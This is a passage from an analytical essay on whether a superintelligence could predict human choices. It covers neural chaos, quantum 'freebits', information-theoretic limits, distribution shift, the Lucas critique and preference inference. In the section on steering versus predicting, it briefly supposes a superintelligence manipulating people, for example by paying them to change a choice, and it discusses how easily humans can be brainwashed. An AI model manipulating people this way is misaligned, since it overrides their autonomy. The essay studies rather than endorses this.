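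In ordinary chaos, a more precise measurement always lets you forecast further ahead. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that some fluids instead have a fixed horizon beyond which no improvement in measurement can extend the forecast, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains. Fluids have small eddies inside larger ones, and the small ones change faster. Suppose that measuring the largest eddies gives an hour of good forecasts, the next size down adds half an hour, the next a quarter of an hour, and so on. The total never passes two hours, however fine the measurement. Brains also have small, fast parts inside larger, slower ones, but whether they have a fixed horizon is unknown.

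### Evidence of chaos in the brain

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), by the same two researchers, collects the evidence on brains, much of it from a 2003 review. The standard equations for a squid's giant nerve fibre have steady, regular and chaotic solutions. Recordings from single neurons in a sea slug and a spiny lobster also show signs of chaos. In a small network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

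Sense organs can switch between regular and chaotic activity, depending on the input. When researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people, the retinas responded the same way to every flash at rates up to nine flashes a second. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 every fourth, and above 15 it was chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically, but a smell the rabbit has learned makes them settle into a regular pattern specific to that smell.

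The evidence for chaos is weakest for the brain as a whole, as AI Impacts admits. An electrode on the scalp picks up millions of neurons at once. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos, because some kinds of noise produce similar patterns. The clear exception is an epileptic seizure, in which uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

Heninger and Johnson say the Lyapunov time for chaos in neurons is typically less than a second. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), they conclude that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop behaving like the original within a second.

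Even with a Lyapunov time of under a second, a forecast can last several seconds if the starting error is small enough. If uncertainty doubles every 0.4 seconds, an error of one part in a million takes about 20 doublings, or eight seconds, to become large. The slowest doubling time, which is the only one for a whole brain, comes from seizures, when the brain is in an unusual state. In the guinea pig neurons, however, 20 doublings would take only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and the random motion of molecules keeps adding new errors.

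A predictor could not avoid these errors by tracking every molecule. It is hard to imagine any technology doing that in a living brain without disturbing it. AI Impacts argues that anyone who could track every molecule could break the second law of thermodynamics, like the demon James Clerk Maxwell imagined, which sorts fast molecules from slow ones. The second law does not strictly forbid such tracking, but requires that it use energy.

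So the firing patterns in a copied brain would probably diverge from the original's within seconds. The two people might still behave alike for much longer, because very different firing patterns could lead to the same action, such as ordering tea.

Heninger and Johnson concede that some human behaviour is plainly predictable, though their argument can seem to rule this out. They suggest that the relevant parts of the brain are sometimes not chaotic, and that chaotic activity can have predictable averages. They add that people have an advantage in predicting each other because their brains are alike. They still think some aspects of behaviour are likely to be inherently unpredictable.

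### Newer experiments

Later work supports the claim that neurons diverge quickly. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, built a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The simulated synapses often failed at random, as real ones do. The researchers ran the simulation twice from the same saved state, changing only the random events. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed between the two runs by more than half as much as they did between unrelated runs. A faint resemblance lasted about 400 milliseconds.

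The researchers then removed the randomness and added one extra spike (the electrical pulse by which a neuron signals) to one neuron. The whole network still ended up in a different pattern of activity, so the simulated network was chaotic even without noise, although noise made the activity diverge faster.

Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to trigger a few extra spikes in single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice, while recording from 100 to 300 neurons nearby. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other neurons were firing more. They estimated that each stimulated neuron raised the firing of more than 450 neighbours.

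A computer program could often identify which neuron the light had stimulated from the neighbours' activity, but its accuracy dropped rapidly once the stimulation ended. The disturbance may have died out, or it may have continued in a different form on each trial, as it would in a chaotic system, leaving no consistent pattern for the program to detect.

Other results show that cortex can respond very reliably. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from neurons in mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers, in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. A neuron that averages 1.5 spikes per touch, for example, has to vary between one and two because it can't fire half a spike. Some of the apparent noise in other experiments may therefore come from unrecorded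 movements and sensations. If so, that part is a problem of missing data, which a better-informed predictor could reduce.

Nolte and colleagues also found that their simulated network, though chaotic when left alone, could respond reliably. When they gave it signals like those that reach the cortex from the senses, the neurons briefly fired at the same times on every run, to within milliseconds. Simulated rat tissue is very different from a person choosing a job, but the result shows that chaos in a network doesn't make all of its responses unpredictable.

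### Whether small disturbances average out

Disturbances among molecules and neurons limit the prediction of behaviour only if they last long enough, and grow large enough, to change what a person does. The electrons in a computer chip move about at random, but the circuits respond only to whether a voltage is high or low, so a program with the same input gives the same result every time. If some level of the brain works like this, a predictor can ignore everything below it.

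Heninger and Johnson doubt that such a level exists for the whole brain, because they found chaos at almost every scale they examined. They think chaos probably amplifies disturbances from atoms up to behaviour in some parts of the brain, in some circumstances, but they admit that an unbroken chain of amplification is hard to demonstrate.

Averaging across neurons could keep small random differences from affecting behaviour. Suppose a decision depends on the average activity of n neurons, each varying randomly and independently. The average varies only 1/√n as much as a single neuron, so with 10,000 neurons the variation shrinks to a hundredth. Spike counts in the simulated rat cortex were also steadier than voltages. Most neurons fired a fairly stable number of spikes per second, although the exact pattern of activity diverged almost at once.

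Two mathematical models of neurons show why irregular firing is weak evidence that a person's choices are unpredictable. In the network described in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, individual spikes varied a great deal, but the network's representation of a stimulus stayed stable. The network had far more neurons than it needed, so many different patterns of spikes could represent the same thing. In the model described in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the input neurons fired at random but the output neurons followed a fixed rule. The output neurons' spikes looked random even in periods when the inputs added no noise.

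Averaging does not remove disturbances that affect many neurons together. A change in alertness, for instance, may shift the activity of millions of them in the same direction. A predictor has a better chance of measuring alertness than the state of one synapse, but it would still have to predict how alertness would change before the person chooses.

A simple model shows when the remaining disturbance matters. Let m be the strength of someone's preference for tea over coffee, and let s be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the disturbance left after averaging. The person takes coffee only if a disturbance towards coffee exceeds m. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, the person takes coffee:

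- about three times in ten million when m = 5s
- about 2% of the time when m = 2s
- about 46% of the time when m = 0.1s

Someone who has drunk tea every morning for thirty years is at the top of this list. Their neurons may be as chaotic as anyone's, but a predictor who knows the habit can ignore the chaos. Someone with hardly any preference is at the bottom. The best possible forecast for that person that leaves out the disturbance is a 54% chance of tea, and more intelligence would not improve it.

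None of the experiments above measured s for a real decision, so they don't show how many choices are near-ties. An important choice, such as whether to accept a job offer, can be a near-tie as easily as a choice of drink. People often deliberate longest when the options seem about equally good.

Near-ties also make later choices harder to predict. Someone who accepts a job after a near-tie will meet different people and face different decisions than if they had turned it down. After 20 near-ties with two options each, there are about a million possible sequences of choices. A superintelligence could not know which one the person would follow, though it might still correctly predict a habit, such as drinking tea, that appears in nearly all of them.

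A predictor can give useful probabilities even for a chaotic brain, as long as the statistics of the chaos are stable. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that a random number generator could replace whatever chaos does in the brain. Such a model would not match a person's choice of tea or coffee on each occasion, but it could choose tea as often as they did. Heninger and Johnson reply that the statistics of chaos can themselves change unpredictably. They do not claim to know whether this happens in brains in ways that affect behaviour.

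### Unknown quantum states

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) proposes a limit that would rule out even reliable probabilities. He calls it "Knightian freedom", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainties with no known odds. Ordinary quantum randomness has known odds. Physicists can't predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but they can state exactly how likely it is to decay in the next hour.

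Aaronson suggests that the universe may also contain "freebits", quantum states left over from its beginning for which nobody can know even the odds. The proposal has three steps:

1. Quantum mechanics forbids anyone to copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem), and measuring such a state generally disturbs it.
2. A freebit might affect a single molecular event in the brain, such as the opening of one of the channels that let charged particles into a neuron.
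3. Chaos might then amplify this event until it changed a decision.

If all this happened, a predictor could not get the information it needed without disturbing the brain it was predicting. It could not give a calibrated probability either, except by luck.

The usual reply is that the brain works classically, meaning without quantum effects, at the scale that matters for behaviour. According to AI Impacts, practically all neuroscientists believe this, although Heninger and Johnson themselves are less sure. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that delicate quantum states in neurons would break down in less than a trillionth of a second. This is a serious problem for theories that treat the brain as a quantum computer, but less of a problem for Aaronson's argument, which requires only a brief microscopic event with large effects, like the atomic decay that makes a Geiger counter click.

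Averaging is a bigger threat to his proposal, because a freebit that opened one channel would make no difference if thousands of other channels outweighed it. Rod cells in the human eye, for example, can respond to a single photon, but AI Impacts notes that the retina does not seem to signal the brain until about ten have arrived. Birds probably use a quantum effect to sense the Earth's magnetic field, so biology can amplify such effects, but AI Impacts knows of no evidence that anything similar happens in the human brain.

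Aaronson accepts that his proposal could fail. The amplification has to be fast enough for freebits to play a part in the decisions people actually make. Ten seconds would be fast enough, but a year would be too slow. Some neurons would also have to be very finely balanced between firing and not firing. Finding that the brain has a clean digital level, like a computer's, would count against the proposal. So would building a machine that could predict people's choices very accurately from scans that left them unharmed.

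Current brain-scan predictions don't refute Aaronson's freebit proposal. He cites experiments that predicted a simple choice seconds ahead with about 60% accuracy, which is low enough that freebits could still affect the choice. He also allows that people may act automatically most of the time, with freebits mattering only in a few consequential choices. This makes the proposal harder to test, because a predictor could be right about thousands of ordinary choices without refuting it.

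There is little reason to believe that freebits affect behaviour. Synapses fail at random, but the odds of failure appear to be stable, and Nolte and colleagues could match them to laboratory measurements. If the other noise in the brain is similar, it limits how often a predictor can be right, but the predictor can still state accurate probabilities.

### Steering instead of predicting

Critics say that arguments from chaos prove too much. If chaos is everywhere, planning requires prediction, and nobody can predict chaotic systems, then neither a superintelligence nor a human can plan. But humans plan all the time, by finding the parts of the world that are regular. A superintelligence might find many more regularities, and we can't learn from chaos theory how many humans have missed.

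AI Impacts accepts much of this. It points out that people already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly but play chess far below the best possible standard, and that physics stops anyone from predicting pinball for long. Predicting people is probably like chess for some choices and like pinball for others. When a human forecaster misjudges a stranger, the cause is usually missing facts or bad inference rather than the uncertainty principle.

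A system can also be hard to predict and easy to steer. In the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a commenter quotes the writer Gwern, who objected that professionals can keep a pinball in play for days and stop only because they get tired. Heninger had already explained how experts do this: they catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, avoiding the chaotic parts of the board. He thought this showed that chaos limits what skill can do, while his critics thought it showed that the limit hardly matters. Experts can get a high score even though they can't predict a long series of bounces between the discs.

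Fast reactions can also replace long-range prediction. One commenter gives the example of fusion reactors, which contain a hot, chaotic gas that would escape within milliseconds if left alone. Fast control systems keep correcting the gas before it drifts far, so they need to predict only a very short time ahead. Chaos also helps whoever is steering, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

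Heninger and Johnson answer that to steer a chaotic system, a controller must act faster than the Lyapunov time and make corrections of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. If a brain amplifies disturbances from its own atoms, a controller would have to make atom-sized corrections inside the brain more than once a second, which it could not do with words or pictures. But if small disturbances average out at some level, the ones that matter come from outside the person, where a controller may be able to influence them. Steering and prediction therefore both depend on whether small disturbances in the brain average out, which is still unknown.

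Heninger and Johnson conclude that people may be harder to manipulate than many expect. They suggest checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have managed, but had not yet done so. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* disagreed, saying that people are already easy to manipulate and that many humans are good at it. Another thought that chaos would help people who got away from a controller, because the controller has to keep intervening and would lose its influence over someone who went on a retreat in the countryside.

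Heninger and Johnson's requirements are right for a controller that wants to dictate everything a brain does, but most steering is less ambitious. Suppose a superintelligence wanted the person who is almost indifferent between tea and coffee to choose tea. It could offer them $50. If this raised their preference for tea from 0.1s to 5s, the chance of coffee would fall from 46% to almost nothing, and the superintelligence would not need to measure or correct any neurons. It would have to know that the person wanted the money and was not a contrarian, but these are ordinary facts about people.

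Chaos therefore limits a system that can change people's options much less than one that can only watch. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must leave the player alone after filling the boxes, so it could not change the player's options once it had made its forecast.

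## What reasoning can and cannot do without data on a situation

A predictor can fail for lack of data even where logic and physics allow a correct forecast. Suppose a traveller has made the same journey 200 times and always taken the train that was both cheapest and fastest. Tomorrow, for the first time, the cheapest train is not the fastest, and a predictor has to forecast which of the two the traveller will take.

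To keep the sums simple, let the traveller care about only one thing, either price or speed. Someone who cared about price would have made exactly these 200 choices, and so would someone who cared about speed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives:

odds on price after the record = odds on price before it × P(record if price) ÷ P(record if speed)

Both probabilities equal 1, so the odds stay where they were. Another 2,000 trips of the same kind would not move them either.

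Any reason to think one motive is more likely must come from other knowledge, such as how most people choose. Suppose this knowledge implies a 60% probability that price is the motive. The best forecast is then the cheap train, with an expected accuracy of 60%, and no reasoning from the same knowledge can raise that figure. A predictor that forecast the cheap train 60% of the time and the fast one 40% of the time would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

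The predictor could do much better by asking a single question. Suppose it asks whether the traveller cares more about the fare or the journey time, and that people in this position answer correctly 90% of the time, whichever motive they have. If it predicts the train that matches the answer, it will be right 90% of the time. It can be 93% sure of the cheap train after the answer "fare", and 86% sure of the fast one after "time".

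But the answer improves accuracy only if it is reliable enough to change the forecast. If it were correct only 55% of the time, price would still be the more likely motive after the answer "time" (0.27 to 0.22). The predictor would forecast the cheap train whatever the answer was, and its accuracy would stay at 60%.

### The data-processing inequality

The traveller's case is an instance of a general theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let C be the choice, R all the evidence the predictor has, and F whatever it works out from that evidence. If F depends on the choice only through the evidence, then:

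I(C; F) ≤ I(C; R)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) In words, processing a record cannot add information about the choice. This holds for any amount of computing power and any method, including methods nobody has thought of.

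When the odds between the two motives are 60 to 40, the predictor needs another 0.97 bits of information to be certain of the motive. The 200 trips provide none of it. An answer that is 90% reliable provides 0.51 bits, and one that is 55% reliable provides about 0.007, which is too little to change the forecast.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the processing loses nothing relevant, and a careless reasoner can lose a lot. Suppose that on one of the 200 days two trains tied for fastest, and the traveller took the cheaper one. This trip fits both motives, but it fits price better. Someone who cared only about speed might have picked the cheaper train half the time, while someone who cared about price would have picked it every time. The trip therefore doubles the odds that the motive was price, from 1.5 to 3, which raises the probability from 60% to 75%.

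A superintelligence would probably notice it, though a human analyst might well not. The inequality allows this because the information was already in the record. It limits what the best possible reasoner could do with some evidence, but doesn't measure how far below that limit people and current machines are.

### Evidence from outside the record

The theorem allows R to include more than one person's train journeys. A superintelligence might have the records of millions of other travellers, including many whose cheapest train was at first also the fastest but later wasn't. It could ask the traveller questions, and it might also have their letters, everything published about why people choose as they do, and medical facts such as a tendency to get sick on long journeys.

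Weak clues add up quickly. Suppose that 70% of price-minded people buy the cheapest coffee in the shop, compared with 30% of speed-minded people. If the traveller buys the cheapest coffee, the odds that they are price-minded are multiplied by 7/3, which raises the probability from 60% to 78%. A second clue of equal strength would raise it to 89%, and a third to 95%.

These figures are right only if the clues are independent, given the motive. Buying cheap coffee and buying cheap bread probably aren't, since someone short of money this month would do both, so the second clue adds much less evidence than the first. A reasoner that treats them as independent will be too confident. Better reasoning helps with finding the clues and judging how far they overlap, but only if somebody has recorded what the traveller buys.

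### How far a little data can go

People often underestimate how much a strong reasoner could infer from little evidence, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average human has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim. The pattern stops after a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits. From its regularities, scientists work out that it may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures follow, ten years apart, and from these the scientists infer much of the physics of the senders' universe.

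Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis".

He names three limits on what evidence can do. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message contains no more information than a compressed version of it. And a bit gives no information about a quantity if the two have exactly zero correlation across all the worlds the reasoner considers probable.

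All three apply to the traveller. Finding out which motive the traveller has takes less than one bit of information, which is tiny by the standards of the story. But the 200 trips compress to one line ("always took the train that was both cheapest and fastest"), which is uncorrelated with the motive.

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that exactly zero correlation is rare. Price-minded people may, for example, book earlier or check the timetable on a different website. This is a reason to expect a superintelligence to predict better than people think. But a tiny correlation, like the 55% reliable answer, provides very little information, so a predictor needs many such clues before its forecast improves much.

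The claim about the apple also concerns which hypotheses a reasoner would think of, which is a different task from finding out which of them is true. In the traveller's case, thinking of them is the easier part, since anyone can list both motives after the first trip. In the story itself, the scientists are brilliant but still need new data to choose between theories that fit the old data. After ten years of work on the first picture, they still have two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, about two minutes of flickering, heavily favour one of them. The third picture then forces a major change to the theory of how the objects move.

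A few frames of a person are also likely to reveal less than a few frames of an apple. Every apple obeys the same laws, and Yudkowsky points out that the laws of our universe are not very complicated. Whether a traveller cares about price or speed depends on their history, which no simple law fixes in advance. The humans in the story manipulate their alien senders only after a long period of watching and talking to them.

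### No-free-lunch theorems

Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight (a method called Solomonoff induction). That weighting is an assumption about the world. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, might seem to show that no such assumption is justified, and therefore that no learner, however intelligent, is better than any other.

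Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with breakfast. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories (tasty every day, tasty twice and then not, and so on) and 128 possible prediction methods. Every one of the 128 methods is:

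- right every day in one history
- wrong once in three histories
- wrong twice in three histories
- wrong every day in one history

So if all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, including expecting tomorrow's oatmeal to be unlike today's.

The weak point is the assumption that all the histories are equally likely. After two tasty breakfasts, two histories remain, one with a tasty third breakfast and one without. The assumption gives them equal weight, so the past has no bearing on the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Applied to the traveller, it would implausibly mean that even if tomorrow's cheapest train were also the fastest, as it was on the last 200 occasions, the traveller would be no more likely to take it than before the first trip.

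In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert denies that the theorems are an argument for giving every possible problem equal weight. He uses equal weighting as a mathematical tool to show that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems that actually arise. Some of his critics overlook his further point that knowing some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell you which method to use. His example is a scientist who always adopts whichever method did worst when tested on fresh data. Across all logically possible worlds, this scientist does as well on average as one who always adopts the method that did best.

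Learners that prefer simple patterns seem to have an advantage in the real world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the data. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits, but real data sets compress easily, and one type of learner can often handle very different data sets. The researchers rearranged tables of figures, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks still learned the patterns, although the tables had no spatial layout.

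Human behaviour also has many regularities, which is why the machine that always predicts "one box" does as well as it does. The no-free-lunch theorems are therefore a poor reason to doubt that a superintelligence could learn to predict people. But preferring simple rules does not help with the forecast about the trains, because "take the cheapest" and "take the fastest" are equally simple. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the no-free-lunch theorems from a model's failure on cases unlike those it learned from.

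### When the situation changes

Researchers call that second problem distribution shift, which means that the cases a predictor is used on come from a different distribution from the cases it learned from. The usual test of a predictive model, fitting it to some of the data and checking it on the rest, cannot detect this. If an analyst sets aside 50 of the traveller's 200 trips for the check, a model that predicts the cheapest train will get all 50 right, and so will a model that predicts the fastest. One of the two models will still be wrong tomorrow, because the cheapest train will not be the fastest.

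*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) separates two kinds of shift. The inputs can change, as when the railway offers a combination of fares and times that the traveller has never faced. The response to the same inputs can also change, as when the traveller gets a pay rise and starts paying for speed. Only the inputs change in tomorrow's choice, so a predictor that knew the motive would not need to learn anything new about the traveller.

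Andrews and colleagues tested how such shifts affect real models, using experiments in which people stated the guaranteed sum of money they considered as good as a given gamble. They compared standard economic theories of risk with "black-box" methods, flexible algorithms that fit whatever pattern is in the data. For most groups of participants, the black boxes predicted slightly better when trained and tested on the same group, but the economic theories were more dependable on new groups. The researchers divided each model's error by the lowest error any of the models could reach on the new group, and calculated a range that should contain this ratio 81% of the time. The range was 1.02 to 2.62 for the leading economic theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for one of the black boxes.

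The reason turned out to be the inputs. When Andrews and colleagues kept only groups that had faced the same gambles, the ranges for all the models were nearly identical. The black boxes had trouble with unfamiliar gambles more than with unfamiliar people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review of this field, cites a similar result from 2019 on payments to poor families that come with conditions. Models based on economic structure gave better policy advice in new contexts than black boxes did. The review adds that economists need more evidence before they can say how widely this holds. (Later experiments have put people in tasks far less like the familiar ones.)

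A model of motives has an advantage with unfamiliar inputs because it applies to cases that nobody has observed. Suppose the predictor learns, from the traveller's choices between taxis and buses, that they will pay up to $20 to save an hour. If tomorrow's cheap train is $15 cheaper and half an hour slower, the fast train costs $30 per hour saved, so the traveller should choose the cheap one. If it is only $5 cheaper, the fast train costs $10 per hour saved, and they should choose the fast one. The predictor can use the $20 figure to forecast the choice for any combination of fare and time, provided that saving an hour on a train is worth as much to the traveller as saving an hour on a bus.

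### When the rules change

A government or company that changes the rules can make people respond differently even though their motives stay the same. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that this made the leading forecasting models of the time useless for judging new policies, however well they forecast in the short run. His argument is known as the Lucas critique.

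Suppose the traveller has always bought a ticket the evening before. A predictor could treat this as a fixed habit and forecast it correctly for years. Then the railway introduces a large discount for booking two weeks ahead. If the traveller bought late only because buying early brought no benefit, the habit will disappear, but the record contains no trips under the new fares.

In one of Lucas's own examples, people spend a fixed fraction of their expected long-run income, which they estimate from past income. An economist can forecast their spending well using a weighted average of their recent incomes. Suppose the government then announces a permanent payment of $1,000 a year. If people spend 90% of their long-run income and know the payment is permanent, they will spend $900 more a year straight away. The economist's formula will underestimate this increase because it is based on how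 people responded to past fluctuations in income. If each earlier year's income gets half the weight of the next, and people discount the future by a factor of 0.95 a year, the formula forecasts an increase of only about $473 in the first year, $686 in the second and $793 in the third.

For a permanent payment, the formula does at least catch up eventually. In Lucas's example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment, the error could be much larger. A study by Hall and Jorgenson had forecast the effect of such credits as though firms expected them to last for ever. But governments offer them temporarily so that firms will hurry to invest before they end. On plausible figures, Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that firms expect to be brief would have about seven times the effect of switching on a permanent one. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for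 one, the ratio is about 4.5. (He expected it to be somewhat smaller in practice, because firms can't adjust their equipment at once.)

In both examples, someone who knew people's motives and expectations could have forecast their response to a policy nobody had tried. The critique therefore gives grounds for optimism as well as doubt about a superintelligence's predictions, because it identifies the kind of knowledge that still applies when the rules change. The expectations are the hard part to know. Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of stable rules that everyone understands, but he saw no reason to hope for accurate forecasts of one-off measures, because the response depends on what people believe about a policy they have never seen before. He thought the novelty of a 1962 tax credit might make those beliefs impossible to reconstruct even afterwards. A superintelligence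 could ask people what they expected, which would help a good deal for many policies.

A model of people's motives also has to be roughly right to be useful. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested small models of the economy across changes in monetary policy. Some of the models that assumed forward-looking, optimising behaviour were less stable than models that extrapolated from the past, and they fitted the data less well. Hurtado, in *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, notes the same weakness in a later generation of models. Their designers meant the basic settings, such as people's tastes, to stay the same when policy changed, but the settings shifted because the models were wrong in other ways. These failures show that a model can include motives and still fail when policy changes. They count against particular theories of what people want, but they don't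 refute Lucas's point that a pattern can end when the rules change.

### Preferences and errors

A model of a person's motives usually describes what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the two can't be separated using behaviour alone. This at first seems to severely limit any predictor that relies on motives.

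Suppose the traveller takes the cheap train tomorrow. Perhaps they want to save money and chose well. Perhaps they want to save time and misread the timetable. They might even want to waste money and be so bad at it that they always do the opposite of what they intend. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, R is a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each outcome, and p is a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes and biases. The person's policy π is the complete list of what they would do in every situation. The observer knows π and looks for a pair that satisfies:

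p(R) = π

For any reward R, some planner p produces π, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless.

Scientists normally deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, and the surprising part of the paper is that it doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Goldblum and colleagues do, by the length of the shortest program. Three absurd explanations come out among the simplest of all:

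- the person wants nothing and carries out π automatically
- the person wants only to do exactly what π lists, and succeeds
- the person wants to avoid doing what π lists, and fails every time

Each takes only a few extra lines of code once π is known. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation, so that the person hates everything they seemed to love and always picks the worst option, also adds almost no length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, and label it a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the three absurd ones because it has to specify every human bias and its exact strength. They conclude that anyone who infers values from behaviour must add assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which observation can't supply.

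This can't limit prediction in the theorem, because the theorem assumes the observer already has the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann state that such an observer "can already perfectly predict" the person's actions. The competing explanations all predict the same choice in every situation, including future ones. A predictor that believed the traveller hated money and always chose badly would predict the same choice of train as one with the sensible view.

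The traveller in the original example is the opposite case, because the predictor knows only part of the policy and the two explanations lead to different predictions for tomorrow. The predictor could find out which prediction is right by observing one trip on a day when the cheapest and fastest trains differ, but no number of trips would reveal whether the traveller likes saving money or hates it and keeps making mistakes.

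The two problems overlap when a predictor uses a guess about preferences and errors to forecast something new. Suppose the traveller once took a slow and expensive train. They may like the scenery on that line, or they may have misread the fares. If the station puts up a clearer display, a traveller who likes the scenery will keep taking the slow train, and one who misread the fares will stop. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, so what the traveller does after the change is evidence about which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't prevent a predictor from learning this. Their absurd explanations can't help forecast the traveller's choice, because a program can construct them only from a policy it already has, and that policy includes what the person would do in front of the new display.

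The result matters more for a system that acts on the traveller's behalf. A booking assistant that mistook a preference for an error, or the reverse, could forecast every choice correctly and still buy the wrong ticket. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared assumptions. A superintelligence could learn to predict those judgements as it predicts other behaviour, but it couldn't prove from behaviour alone that they were correct.

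### Known and unsuspected gaps

If a predictor recognises that the 200 trips cannot separate the effect of price from that of speed, it can work out which question is worth asking. It can also forecast a 60% chance that the person will take the cheap train, and that probability will be calibrated if its other knowledge is sound.

Suppose a second predictor has noticed that the traveller always takes the cheapest train, but has never thought about speed. It counts 200 successes out of 200. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a run of results, adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives 201/202, or 99.5%. Both predictors forecast the cheap train and have a 60% chance of being right. The first has an expected Brier score of 0.24 and the second about 0.40, where lower is better.

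The overconfident predictor's mistake doesn't show in its record, because it has been right on every trip and its high confidence on those trips was justified. Even a sound learning method can lead to this mistake. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that most learning methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate explanations, and that their mathematical guarantees are relative to that set. If the set includes "take the cheapest" but not "take the fastest", a good method will select "take the cheapest", and nothing in the record will count against it.

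Hendry (2000) blames failures in economic forecasting on large, unexpected shifts rather than on the Lucas critique. He adds that unless a model exactly matches the process that generates the data, nobody can prove that the true causes will forecast better than variables that merely happened to move with the outcome. He recommends forecasting rules that remain usable after such shifts. Forecasters in Lucas's time already used one such rule, adjusting the model by the average error after a run of errors in the same direction. This works for a quantity forecast every few months, but it can't help predict the first choice a person makes in a new situation.

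A predictor could also allow for surprises by attaching a margin of error based on how well its models did when the setting changed before. Andrews and colleagues calculated ranges of this kind, with a guarantee that holds if the new setting is a random draw from the same source as the old ones. They also offer a version for when the source has changed, but according to the 2025 review, the change must not be too great. A predictor that has seen fares change many times may have a good idea of how often it mispredicts their effects without knowing how well it would do if the railway closed.

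Greater intelligence helps more with unsuspected gaps in the data than with known ones. A superintelligence could list far more explanations of a record than any human analyst and check whether they predict different things for tomorrow. In the traveller's case, it would only have to notice that the cheapest train had always been the fastest. This would lower its confidence from 99.5% to 60% without making it right any more often, but it would then know to ask about the fare and the journey time. It could still miss an explanation that depended on something absent from all its evidence, such as a friend who has just started commuting on the slow train.

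## Laboratory tests of prediction in familiar tasks

In a laboratory, researchers can test a predictor on a task for which it already has plenty of data, using the same kinds of questions and people as in that data. This avoids most of the problems new situations cause, but people still answer the same question differently on different days. Researchers can measure this inconsistency by asking each question twice.

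### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a survey asks Ana whether most people can be trusted. On any given day there is an 80% chance that she says yes, and nothing on record explains why she sometimes says no. If researchers ask her on two different days, her answers match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The best possible predictor forecasts "yes" every time and is right 80% of the time, so her noise ceiling is 80%.

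Someone who fully knew Ana's tendencies could predict her answers better than one noisy earlier answer does, so the ceiling on prediction is higher than 68%. For other people, the ceiling can equal the rate at which their own answers match. Ben, for example, always gives the same answer to half of the questions and in effect tosses a coin for the rest. His answers match 75% of the time, and nobody could predict more than 75% of them on average.

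Suppose a person gives their most common answer to a question with probability m. The chance that two of their answers match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible answers, which is at least m² and at most m. So if their repeated answers match at a rate A, the noise ceiling m lies between A and √A.

This assumes the two answers are independent and nothing changed between them. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more consistent than they are, and people who have really changed their minds will look less consistent. The ceiling also depends on what the predictor can observe. If Ana says no only after a bad night's sleep, a predictor with a record of her sleep could beat 80%.

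### Agents built from interviews

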